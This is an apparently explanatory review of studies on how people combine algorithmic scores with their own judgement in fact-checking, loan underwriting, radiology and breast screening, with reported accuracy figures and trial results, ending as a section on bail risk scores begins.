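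Since people underused the score, a designer might try exaggerating it, as the hotel software company did. Agarwal and colleagues calculate what would happen if the designer reported every score of 0.75 or more as 1 and every score of 0.32 or less as 0, with smaller distortions in between. If people kept responding to the numbers as before, accuracy would reach 74.7%. Once they learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for undistorted scores. This is because the exaggeration hides differences between scores that people could have used.

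### What to show people on the cases they get

A designer could also ask people for their own judgement first and let a program combine it with the algorithm's score. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best such program would be right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from selective automation. For confident scores, the program does no better than the algorithm alone, because what people know is almost never strong enough to change the answer. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proves that, in general, consulting a person is valuable only if what she knows could change the decision.

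In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared human raters with a fact-checking AI that could search the web. Both rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters and 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

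Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the 280 sentences. The table shows individual accuracy for raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations, not its reasoning or verdict.

| On the 280 uncertain sentences | Without help | With the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI's own verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| When the AI's own verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |
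| All | 69.3% | 73.3% |

When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the AI was right but fell where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The evidence gave raters something to judge for themselves, whereas a score near one half in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment indicated only that the algorithm was uncertain.

Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the uncertain sentences went to a majority vote of raters who saw the AI's evidence. That was two points higher than with unaided raters, but some of the gain may come from practice, because the raters with evidence worked in a later round that was open to people who had done the task before. In a still later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unaided raters. By then the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and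 confidence made raters less accurate than giving them no help.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in 35,613 judgements across eight datasets. People given the forms of assistance it tested corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

### What happens when the algorithm improves

V describes how people respond to a score, so Agarwal and colleagues can use it to predict results for a better algorithm without recruiting anyone new. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, to score 5,000 of the statements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced the model in July 2026 as the company's flagship.

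| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case with the score in view (predicted) | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split between people and algorithm (predicted) | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Cases sent to people under the best split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people decide everything was predicted to be about as accurate as letting the algorithm decide. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would lose more than three correct answers in every hundred. Unlike in the caseworker example, a better score still makes people more accurate, but they override it too often to match the algorithm's accuracy.

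Under the best split, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would add only about 0.4 points to overall accuracy, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. Most of the statements sent to people have scores close to 0.33 or 0.69, where people are hardly more accurate than the algorithm. If people spent as long on each statement as they did in the experiment, each extra correct answer would take about 25 minutes of work.

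This agrees with a result from Amin and colleagues' model, in which a person working with an AI can do better than either alone only when the AI's capability is within a certain range. Above that range, the AI should decide by itself. The upper limit of the range falls as the AI's evidence overlaps more with the person's.

Overlap is also the main reason to doubt the prediction, which assumes that people would respond to a score of 0.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to a 0.6 from GPT-4o, and do equally well. GPT-4o had no internet access, so participants who searched Google could find information it lacked. A model that has searched the web and is still unsure has probably read many of the pages a participant would find. The participant's search would then add less than V implies, and the best split might gain even less than 0.4 points. On the other hand, people might defer more to a model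 they know is better, in which case 83.0% is too low an estimate of their accuracy when they decide every case.

The scores for the two models also come from different methods. GPT-5.6 Sol's next-word probabilities aren't readily available, so Agarwal and colleagues prompted it for a probability, and it often gave a rounded one. Using the same method with GPT-4o lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%.

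At this level of accuracy, errors in the labels matter too. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database, and found that in 12 of them the label was wrong or ambiguous. In an earlier check of 50 random statements, they disagreed with three labels and found too little information to judge three more. Those six are 12% of the sample, close to the 13.6% of statements that the model gets wrong according to the labels. Its true accuracy is therefore probably well above 86.4%, and a database with this many doubtful labels can't reliably measure a human contribution of 0.4 points.

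Another experiment, however, found that people added very little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) divided cases between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence. This reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so sending people the low-confidence cases caught few of its errors. Selective automation depends on a score that shows where the algorithm is likely to fail, so a more accurate model with a less informative score could make it harder to choose which cases people should decide.

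### Amateurs and undisputed facts

The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 come from amateurs who spent less than a minute on each statement. Better reviewers would beat the algorithm over a wider range. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, so even the same people may need new cut-offs after some practice. Differences among Agarwal and colleagues' participants mattered less. When the researchers grouped people by effort, comprehension or earlier performance and designed a separate policy for each group, predicted accuracy under the best policy rose by at most 0.3 points.

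The participants also learned the right answer after every statement, so they could find out how far to trust the score and their own judgment. Few professional reviewers get such feedback. A caseworker who refuses a claim may never learn whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

The statements were politically neutral, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may use advice differently when they want a claim to be true. Statements from Wikipedia are also simpler than much of what fact-checkers deal with. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that their database leaves out cherry-picking, where someone combines true facts to give a false impression. Human judgement could help more with such claims, but the score would be harder to calibrate because people would disagree about which answer is right.

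## Loan underwriting: showing people less of the score

In the fact-checking experiment, people gave too little weight to confident scores, and the best policy was to let the algorithm alone decide the statements that received them. Many lenders can't do that. According to *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), American mortgage lenders keep a person in charge partly because they remain liable for bad loans and may have to defend a refusal against a charge of discrimination. The paper proposes dividing the score into a few bands at carefully chosen thresholds and telling the loan officer only which band an application falls into. She still makes every decision, and the lender tells her nothing false.

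Lenders already use coarse advice. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy American mortgages, run automated systems that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong ask where to draw the boundaries between such categories.

### Why less detail can help

When a loan officer wants what the lender wants, showing her score bands instead of the exact score can help only if she makes mistakes in weighing the evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if she reasons correctly, no set of bands serves her better than the exact score.

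Suppose the score is the estimated probability that an applicant will repay, and half of all applicants do. An officer reads an application that looks weak, and only one in five applicants with similar applications repays. The algorithm has used everything in the application, plus data she doesn't have, and gives a score of 0.9. That score already reflects the weak points, so she should estimate 0.9 and approve the loan.

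Instead, she counts the weak points a second time and gives the score too little weight. Suppose she takes the square root of the score's odds, so that nine to one becomes three to one. Her own reading of the application gives odds of one to four. Multiplying the two gives three to four, a probability of 0.43, so she denies the loan.

If the score had been 0.98, she would have shrunk its odds from 49 to 1 to 7 to 1, reached an estimate of 0.64 and approved the application. Suppose equal numbers of weak-looking applications score 0.9 and 0.98, and the lender shows her the word "approve" instead of either score. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, she responds to a label with the average of the estimates she would have made at each score it covers. That average is 0.53, so she approves the applications at both scores.

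Unlike an exaggerated score, the label still works when the loan officer knows exactly which scores it covers, as long as she keeps making the same mistakes.

### Where to put the threshold

The lender's choice of threshold affects both what the label recommends and whether the officer follows it. To see how these interact, take 400 weak-looking applications with high scores, 100 each at 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98. Take another 400 with the same scores that look only slightly weak, of a kind that two applicants in five repay. (All other applications score 0.1, and she denies them whatever the lender shows her.)

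| What the officer sees | Weak-looking: scores she approves | Right decisions | Slightly weak: scores she approves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.98 | 168 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.98 | 308 |
| "Yes" above 0.85, otherwise "no" | 0.9, 0.98 | 248 | 0.9, 0.98 | 248 |
| "Yes" above 0.5, otherwise "no" | None | 72 | All four | 328 |

The algorithm alone would approve all 800 and be right 328 times in each group.

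With the threshold at 0.85, "yes" is strong enough for her to follow even when the application looks weak. But "no" covers scores of 0.6 and 0.8, which she should approve, so she does worse on the slightly weak applications than she would with exact scores. With the threshold at 0.5, following either label would lead her to the right decision. But "yes" is weaker evidence, so she ignores it when an application looks weak and denies even those scored 0.98, which she would have approved if she had seen the score.

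Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the lender knew how each application looked to the loan officer, it could always find a threshold at which showing her two labels works better than showing her the exact score. The lender usually doesn't know this, and they show that the best single threshold is then close to the score at which someone who had only the score would switch from denying to approving. This result requires that a small change in the threshold affects few officers' willingness to follow the label, and that the officers who follow it have readings typical of the whole group. The weak-looking applications in the example violate the first condition. If they were rare, say one for every ten slightly weak ones, a threshold of 0.5 would do best of the three policies.

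If a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, lending is profitable on average only when the probability of repayment is above 0.8. A label that recommended every loan above 0.5 would lose the lender money on the loans between 0.5 and 0.8.

When the lender doesn't know the officer's reading, the theory identifies a good threshold but doesn't show that two labels beat the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong ran an experiment to test whether they do.

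### Fifty loans, five kinds of advice

For *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2024) recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors in October and November 2024. Their preregistered plan was to recruit 300. Participants had worked in lending for 12 years on average, and they judged real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. They saw the loan amount, the yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three outside credit scores. The algorithm was trained on 300,000 Home Credit applications and used all of this information and more.

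After ten practice decisions without a score, each participant made ten decisions under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no score, and in another they saw the exact score from 0 to 100. In the other three, they learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. Participants knew the threshold and how well the algorithm performed. They were paid ten cents each time they approved a loan that the borrower had repaid on time or denied one that the borrower had not. Because both kinds of correct decision paid the same, under the theory the threshold of 50 should work best, and Dreyfuss and Hoong preregistered that prediction.

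| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No score | 67.8% |
| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |
| Algorithm alone | 82% |

The threshold of 50 improved accuracy more than any other kind of advice. The exact score raised accuracy by only two points over no score, which was not statistically significant. Approving every loan would have been right 66% of the time, and experienced specialists barely improved on that without a score or with the threshold of 70.

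A threshold of 70 does harm because participants who follow a "no" turn down applicants who score between 50 and 70, most of whom repay. A threshold of 30 leads them to accept applicants who score between 30 and 50, most of whom don't repay. As the threshold rose, participants approved more of the applications marked "yes" and more of those marked "no", but not enough to make up for a badly placed threshold. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let participants choose a threshold, many picked one above 50, perhaps because their training emphasises finding clearly good applicants over weeding out bad ones.

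The advantage of the 50 threshold over the exact score is less certain than its advantage over no score. It shrinks from 4.0 to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications participants judged in each condition. Among the 96 participants recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted difference was 1.8 points and not significant. The regression details also suggest that everyone judged the same 50 applications. If so, the algorithm's 82% means it got 41 of 50 right, and its accuracy on a different set of applications could have differed by several points.

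The experiment used only applications from people whose loans Home Credit had approved, since nobody knows whether the others would have repaid. It therefore can't show how well specialists identify the applicants a lender's existing process already turns away.

### Which decisions changed

The label helped most with middling scores. For applications that scored from 34 to 66, accuracy was 57.8% with the exact score and 66.3% with the 50 threshold. For higher scores, the gain was under three percentage points. A specialist who sees a score of 55 may find it too weak to change her mind, but "above 50" also covers scores in the nineties, so that label is more persuasive. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants whom participants would otherwise have denied.

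In most cases, participants had also estimated the chance of repayment before they saw any advice. Where that first estimate was between 34% and 66%, showing the label instead of the exact score raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.8%. Where it was 33% or lower, accuracy was 58.9% with the exact score and 58.3% with the label. The pattern is similar to that of the invented officer, who followed a "yes" at 0.5 when an application looked slightly weak but not when it looked very weak.

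People who need a stronger "yes" might do better with a higher threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong modelled each participant's decisions and predicted that 55% should keep the threshold of 50, 30% should get 70 and 15% should get 30. That would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but the prediction is based on ten decisions per person under each condition. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered an experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to test it on 200 to 300 loan specialists. The registration lists no results.

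### Why fact-checkers needed the exact score and lenders did not

Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that fact-checkers did no better with coarse advice than with the exact score. The results differ largely because the fact-checkers could search the internet and the algorithm could not. When their evidence contradicted the score, they were sometimes right, and they needed to know how strong the score was to judge when to trust that evidence.

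The loan specialists had no such evidence. Dreyfuss and Hoong find that once the score is known, a participant's own reading of the application does not improve the prediction of repayment. Each override therefore lowers expected accuracy, so any advice that makes people comply more often also makes them more accurate. The lending result is therefore close to the two-message advice that a designer who wants people to agree with the algorithm would choose using Agarwal and colleagues' method.

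The overlap in information also undermines that method's main assumption, that accuracy depends only on the posterior. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume instead that a higher score, or a more favourable label, never makes an officer less likely to approve. Neither assumption implies the other, so the two theories can lead to different advice for the same task.

Lenders that could automate would have little use for either kind of advice. Agarwal and colleagues point out that automation would beat collaboration in the lending experiment, by 82% to 73.8%. That gap is twice the label's gain over the exact score. In fact-checking, automation took over the cases where people most underused the score, so coarse advice had less room to improve decisions. The case for coarse labels is strongest where a person must make every decision but has little information that the algorithm lacks.

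Loan officers who interview applicants may have private information about them, and Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running experiments in which people have such information. A label that leads an officer to drop a mistaken objection could also lead her to drop a valid one.

The two experiments also worded their advice differently. Agarwal and colleagues always showed a probability, even when they pooled scores, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong replaced the number with "yes" or "no". Some of the gain could come from participants reading "yes" as a recommendation. Wording alone isn't enough, because the same wording produced poor results at 30 and 70. But no condition showed the exact score together with a "yes" or "no", so the experiment can't separate the effect of hiding detail from that of recommending an action.

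### Whether the officer opens the file

In the experiment, participants always saw the application, and nine times in ten they saw it before the advice. They couldn't request more documents or call an employer. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether a label changes which cases people review. Participants with the 50 threshold spent 42.6 seconds on each application, about three seconds less than with the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this is because a yes or no takes less effort to interpret, but the timings are also consistent with participants looking at the application less carefully.

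The nearest direct evidence comes from fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study, who were free to search. They reported using outside sources for 63.3% of statements when shown the three-value signal and 63.0% when shown the exact score, so coarser advice barely changed how often they used them. However, the three-value signal had a middle value for uncertain statements, which a yes-or-no signal lacks.

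That middle value could matter a great deal to an officer who decides for herself when to investigate. Suppose she reasons correctly and has the same review region as the caseworker, from 0.17 to 0.83. Suppose also that of 1,000 applications, 400 score 0.95, 400 score 0.05, 100 score 0.6 and 100 score 0.4.

| What the officer sees | Applications reviewed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 200 | 50 |
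| "Yes" above 0.5, otherwise "no" | 0 | 120 |
| "Yes" above 0.83, "no" below 0.17, otherwise "refer" | 200 | 50 |

With two labels, 88% of the applicants marked "yes" repay and 12% of those marked "no" do. Both figures are outside her review region, so she reviews nobody, including the 200 applicants the algorithm is unsure about. If scores were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average score would be 0.75 for applicants marked "yes" and 0.25 for those marked "no", both within her review region. She would then review every application, even those that score 0.99.

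A threshold of 0.5 suits an officer who can only approve or deny. If she can also investigate, the labels need boundaries at both ends of the range of scores she would investigate.

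## Radiology: readers who discount the AI, and trials that route scans

Radiologists see the same image as the AI but also know the patient's history. This gives them an advantage over the AI that the loan specialists didn't have over their algorithm, though a smaller one than the fact-checkers had from being able to search for more information. In an experiment with chest X-rays, showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Breast-screening trials have instead used an AI's score to decide how many radiologists read each scan, and have found more cancers with less work.

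### Chest X-rays with and without a prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients of Stanford University's hospital. They first released the paper in July 2023, before two of them worked on the fact-checking experiment.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), both or neither. For each possible finding, they estimated a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, not the clinical history.

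Most participants saw each patient once. But 33 radiologists in Vietnam assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, so that the study could measure how a prediction changes one radiologist's view of one patient. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that average. This standard slightly favours the radiologists, because the specialists saw the clinical history and the AI did not, but the main results held under several other standards.

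The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in and around the heart. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, so the two together could have beaten the AI alone.

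Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their own assessments about 18% of the way towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. They also took 4% longer, so the advice had not led them to put less effort into reading the scans. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a condition near zero, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. Extra information can't make someone who reasons correctly less accurate, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in combining the AI's evidence with their own.

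### Counting the same image twice

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave their own evidence and the AI's. As in the fact-checking study, the weights are exponents on the odds, and correct reasoning gives both sources a weight of 1. The estimates were 0.88 for the radiologists' own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. The radiologists therefore gave their own evidence about the right weight, unlike the overconfident amateur fact-checkers, but heavily discounted the AI's.

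Discounting can't explain why the AI's predictions did harm. A radiologist who adjusts her assessment too little in the right direction may fail to correct a mistake, but she won't turn a sound decision into a poor one. The harm came from *correlation neglect*, treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as unrelated to what they had seen in the same image.

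The physician who counted one blood test twice became too sure of a correct conclusion. Correlation neglect can also push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a patient's scan and puts the probability at 0.30. The AI's prediction, which already accounts for the shadow and everything else she knows, is 0.25, so she should lower her estimate to match.

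But 0.25 is well above one in ten, so if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, it triples her odds and raises her probability of the condition from 0.30 to 0.56. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at 0.39. The typical radiologist in the study considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one in three. She would rightly have decided against follow-up on her own, but the AI's prediction leads her to order it.

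In this case, her distrust of the AI limits the damage. Persuading her to give the prediction full weight without explaining the overlap would make her mistake worse.

The data show the same pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists raised their estimates on average after seeing it, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted readings by what correlation neglect should do to them:

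| Expected effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 0 or 1. The three changes, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel out, so the average effect was close to zero.

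About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work showing that experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict who benefits, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gain more. Moehring, interviewed by Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, suggested training people to combine probabilities better, or training AI systems to focus on information their users don't already have. The second approach might produce an AI that is less accurate but more useful to radiologists.

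### The AI or the radiologist, but rarely both

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI, a radiologist who sees the prediction, or a radiologist who doesn't. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As misses become more expensive, radiologists should read more cases, up to 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction.

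AI assistance mostly helps in cases that don't need a radiologist. When the AI predicts with high confidence that a condition is absent, seeing the prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone is more accurate still. When the AI's prediction is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and they do even better without seeing its prediction. Assistance doesn't save them time either. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the most accurate way to divide cases between them and the AI leads to fewer serious mistakes and saves about $4.90 of reading time per patient. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

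If radiologists reasoned correctly, they should see the AI's prediction for every case they read. The AI should still decide 21% of cases alone, even if a miss cost $10,000, because a radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases.

In fact-checking, by contrast, people did about equally well on the uncertain statements with or without the score. Their evidence overlapped less with their algorithm's than the radiologists' did, which probably explains the difference. In the model by Amin and colleagues, AI assistance is never the best arrangement when this overlap is high. As the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

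The proposed split is a calculation, and no radiologist in the experiment worked under it. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might read them differently. The calculation also treats each condition separately, although one chest X-ray can show several.

### One reader or two

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every screening mammogram. About five or six women in a thousand turn out to have cancer, so most second readings find nothing. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used an AI's score to decide which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

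*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the escalation rule. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as "extra-high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists could see the score throughout but turned on the AI's marks on the image only at the end of their own reading. They could refer difficult scans from either group to a meeting of two radiologists.

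The score ranks scans and is not a calibrated probability. Even a scan that scores 10 usually shows no cancer. In the AI group, 3,800 scans scored 10 and screening found 338 cancers in the whole group, so fewer than one in eleven of the high-scoring scans can have led to a cancer diagnosis. The rule therefore gives second readings to scans that are still uncertain. If missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman, a second opinion is most likely to matter on these scans, and Chow's rule would also send them for inspection.

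| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

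Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for at least two years. *Interval cancers*, the trial's main outcome, are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in their rate. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher).

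Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but judging by the rates, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group did not have more of the least aggressive early cancers. The trial has not shown whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

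### Screening studies in other countries

The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. It was not randomised, and the 119 radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use an AI-supported viewer. Two radiologists still read each scan. The viewer tagged more than half of the scans as "normal" and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious.

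After adjusting for the readers and the AI's predictions, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found cancer in 6.7 women per 1,000 with the viewer and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was slightly lower with the viewer. Radiologists using it typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal", 30 seconds on one without a tag and 99 seconds on one that could trigger an alert. Like the fact-checkers, they shifted their attention, but they still read the "normal" scans.

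A Spanish trial took automation further. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, compared two ways of reading scans from the same 31,301 women. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans without a human reading and assisted radiologists with the rest. The AI method reduced the workload by 62% for ordinary digital mammograms and by 66% for tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional picture. With ordinary mammograms, it found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and led to more recalls. With tomosynthesis, detection and recall rates were stable.

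### Why a fixed rule can work where advice fails

In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, and a low score could remove only the second reader. The caseworker who got a good score stopped reviewing, and the physician with the flag stopped testing, but a radiologist in MASAI could not skip a scan whose score made it seem not worth her time. The trial had set the rule for assigning second readers in advance, so the assignment did not depend on how busy or confident she was that day.

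The readers were also skilled. Of the 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 scans a year, and 14 had more than five years' experience. Their first reading was a serious check, and the rule removed the second readings that were least likely to find anything.

They also learned how some of their decisions turned out. Recalled women had further tests, and the researchers later looked for missed cancers in a cancer registry. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that it grew because feedback from recalls helped the readers learn to use the AI. But the interim rates reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, imply a gain of roughly 60% among the remaining women. Learning alone seems unlikely to produce so large a rise, so chance probably played a part.

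MASAI doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because its radiologists also saw the AI's score and marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists slower to recall women with low-risk scans and slower to dismiss high-risk scans. A mark on a mammogram points to a particular spot that the radiologist can examine for herself, much like the search results and quotations that helped raters check facts. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment got only probabilities, so its discouraging result may not apply here.

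A Korean study also suggests that AI assistance can work without routing. Single readers found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly, according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The case for keeping radiologists and AI apart may therefore apply mainly when the AI gives only a probability.

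### Flags that readers dismiss

The radiologists in MASAI often overrode the AI. The software flagged 655 scans as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9%, dismissing about 400 flags. Hernström and colleagues regard this as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision, because recalling everyone the AI flagged would have produced many more false positives. But a woman who isn't recalled has no further tests, so a wrongly dismissed flag is discovered only if her cancer appears later.

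In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, alerts appeared only after a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

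Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Neither these counts nor the Swedish ones measure how many of the dismissed flags were right. Indirect evidence suggests that some were, since *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the software used in MASAI correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. In an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, readers could not dismiss a flag on their own. If the AI's score exceeded a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it.

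### The AI deciding alone

Every scan in MASAI was read by at least one radiologist, and no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. The trial therefore shows that radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it, but not whether they did better than the AI alone would have.

An earlier German study did make that comparison, using old scans. The table gives its results, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*.

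| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI clears normal scans and assists with the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

Dividing the work beat both benchmarks, but only in a simulation.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose scans had that tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Automation would have spared the other 1,885 a recall but missed the 20 cancers at that screening. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans just as well if they no longer saw any easy ones.

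In the Spanish trial, the AI cleared scans without a human reading, but two radiologists also read the same scans under the standard method, so no woman depended on the AI alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI as the only initial reader found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 0.98, interval 0.93 to 1.04). Even then, the AI only selected scans for the consensus meeting, where radiologists decided whom to recall.

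England began a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It tests whether AI can replace the second of the two readers, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026), so the first reader is still human.

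## Bail decisions: judges who override a risk score

A judge who wrongly keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns of the mistake, because the defendant has no chance to show that he would have behaved well. This makes it hard to tell whether judges improve on the risk scores that American courts give them, and the evidence is mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, find that nine in ten judges in one city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, find that in a Wisconsin county the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges.

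### What the tools predict and what the judge adds

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A risk tool estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released. Both count as pretrial misconduct.

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime on six-level scales. It also gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these results with local considerations, such as the jurisdiction's resources, and recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without a deposit.

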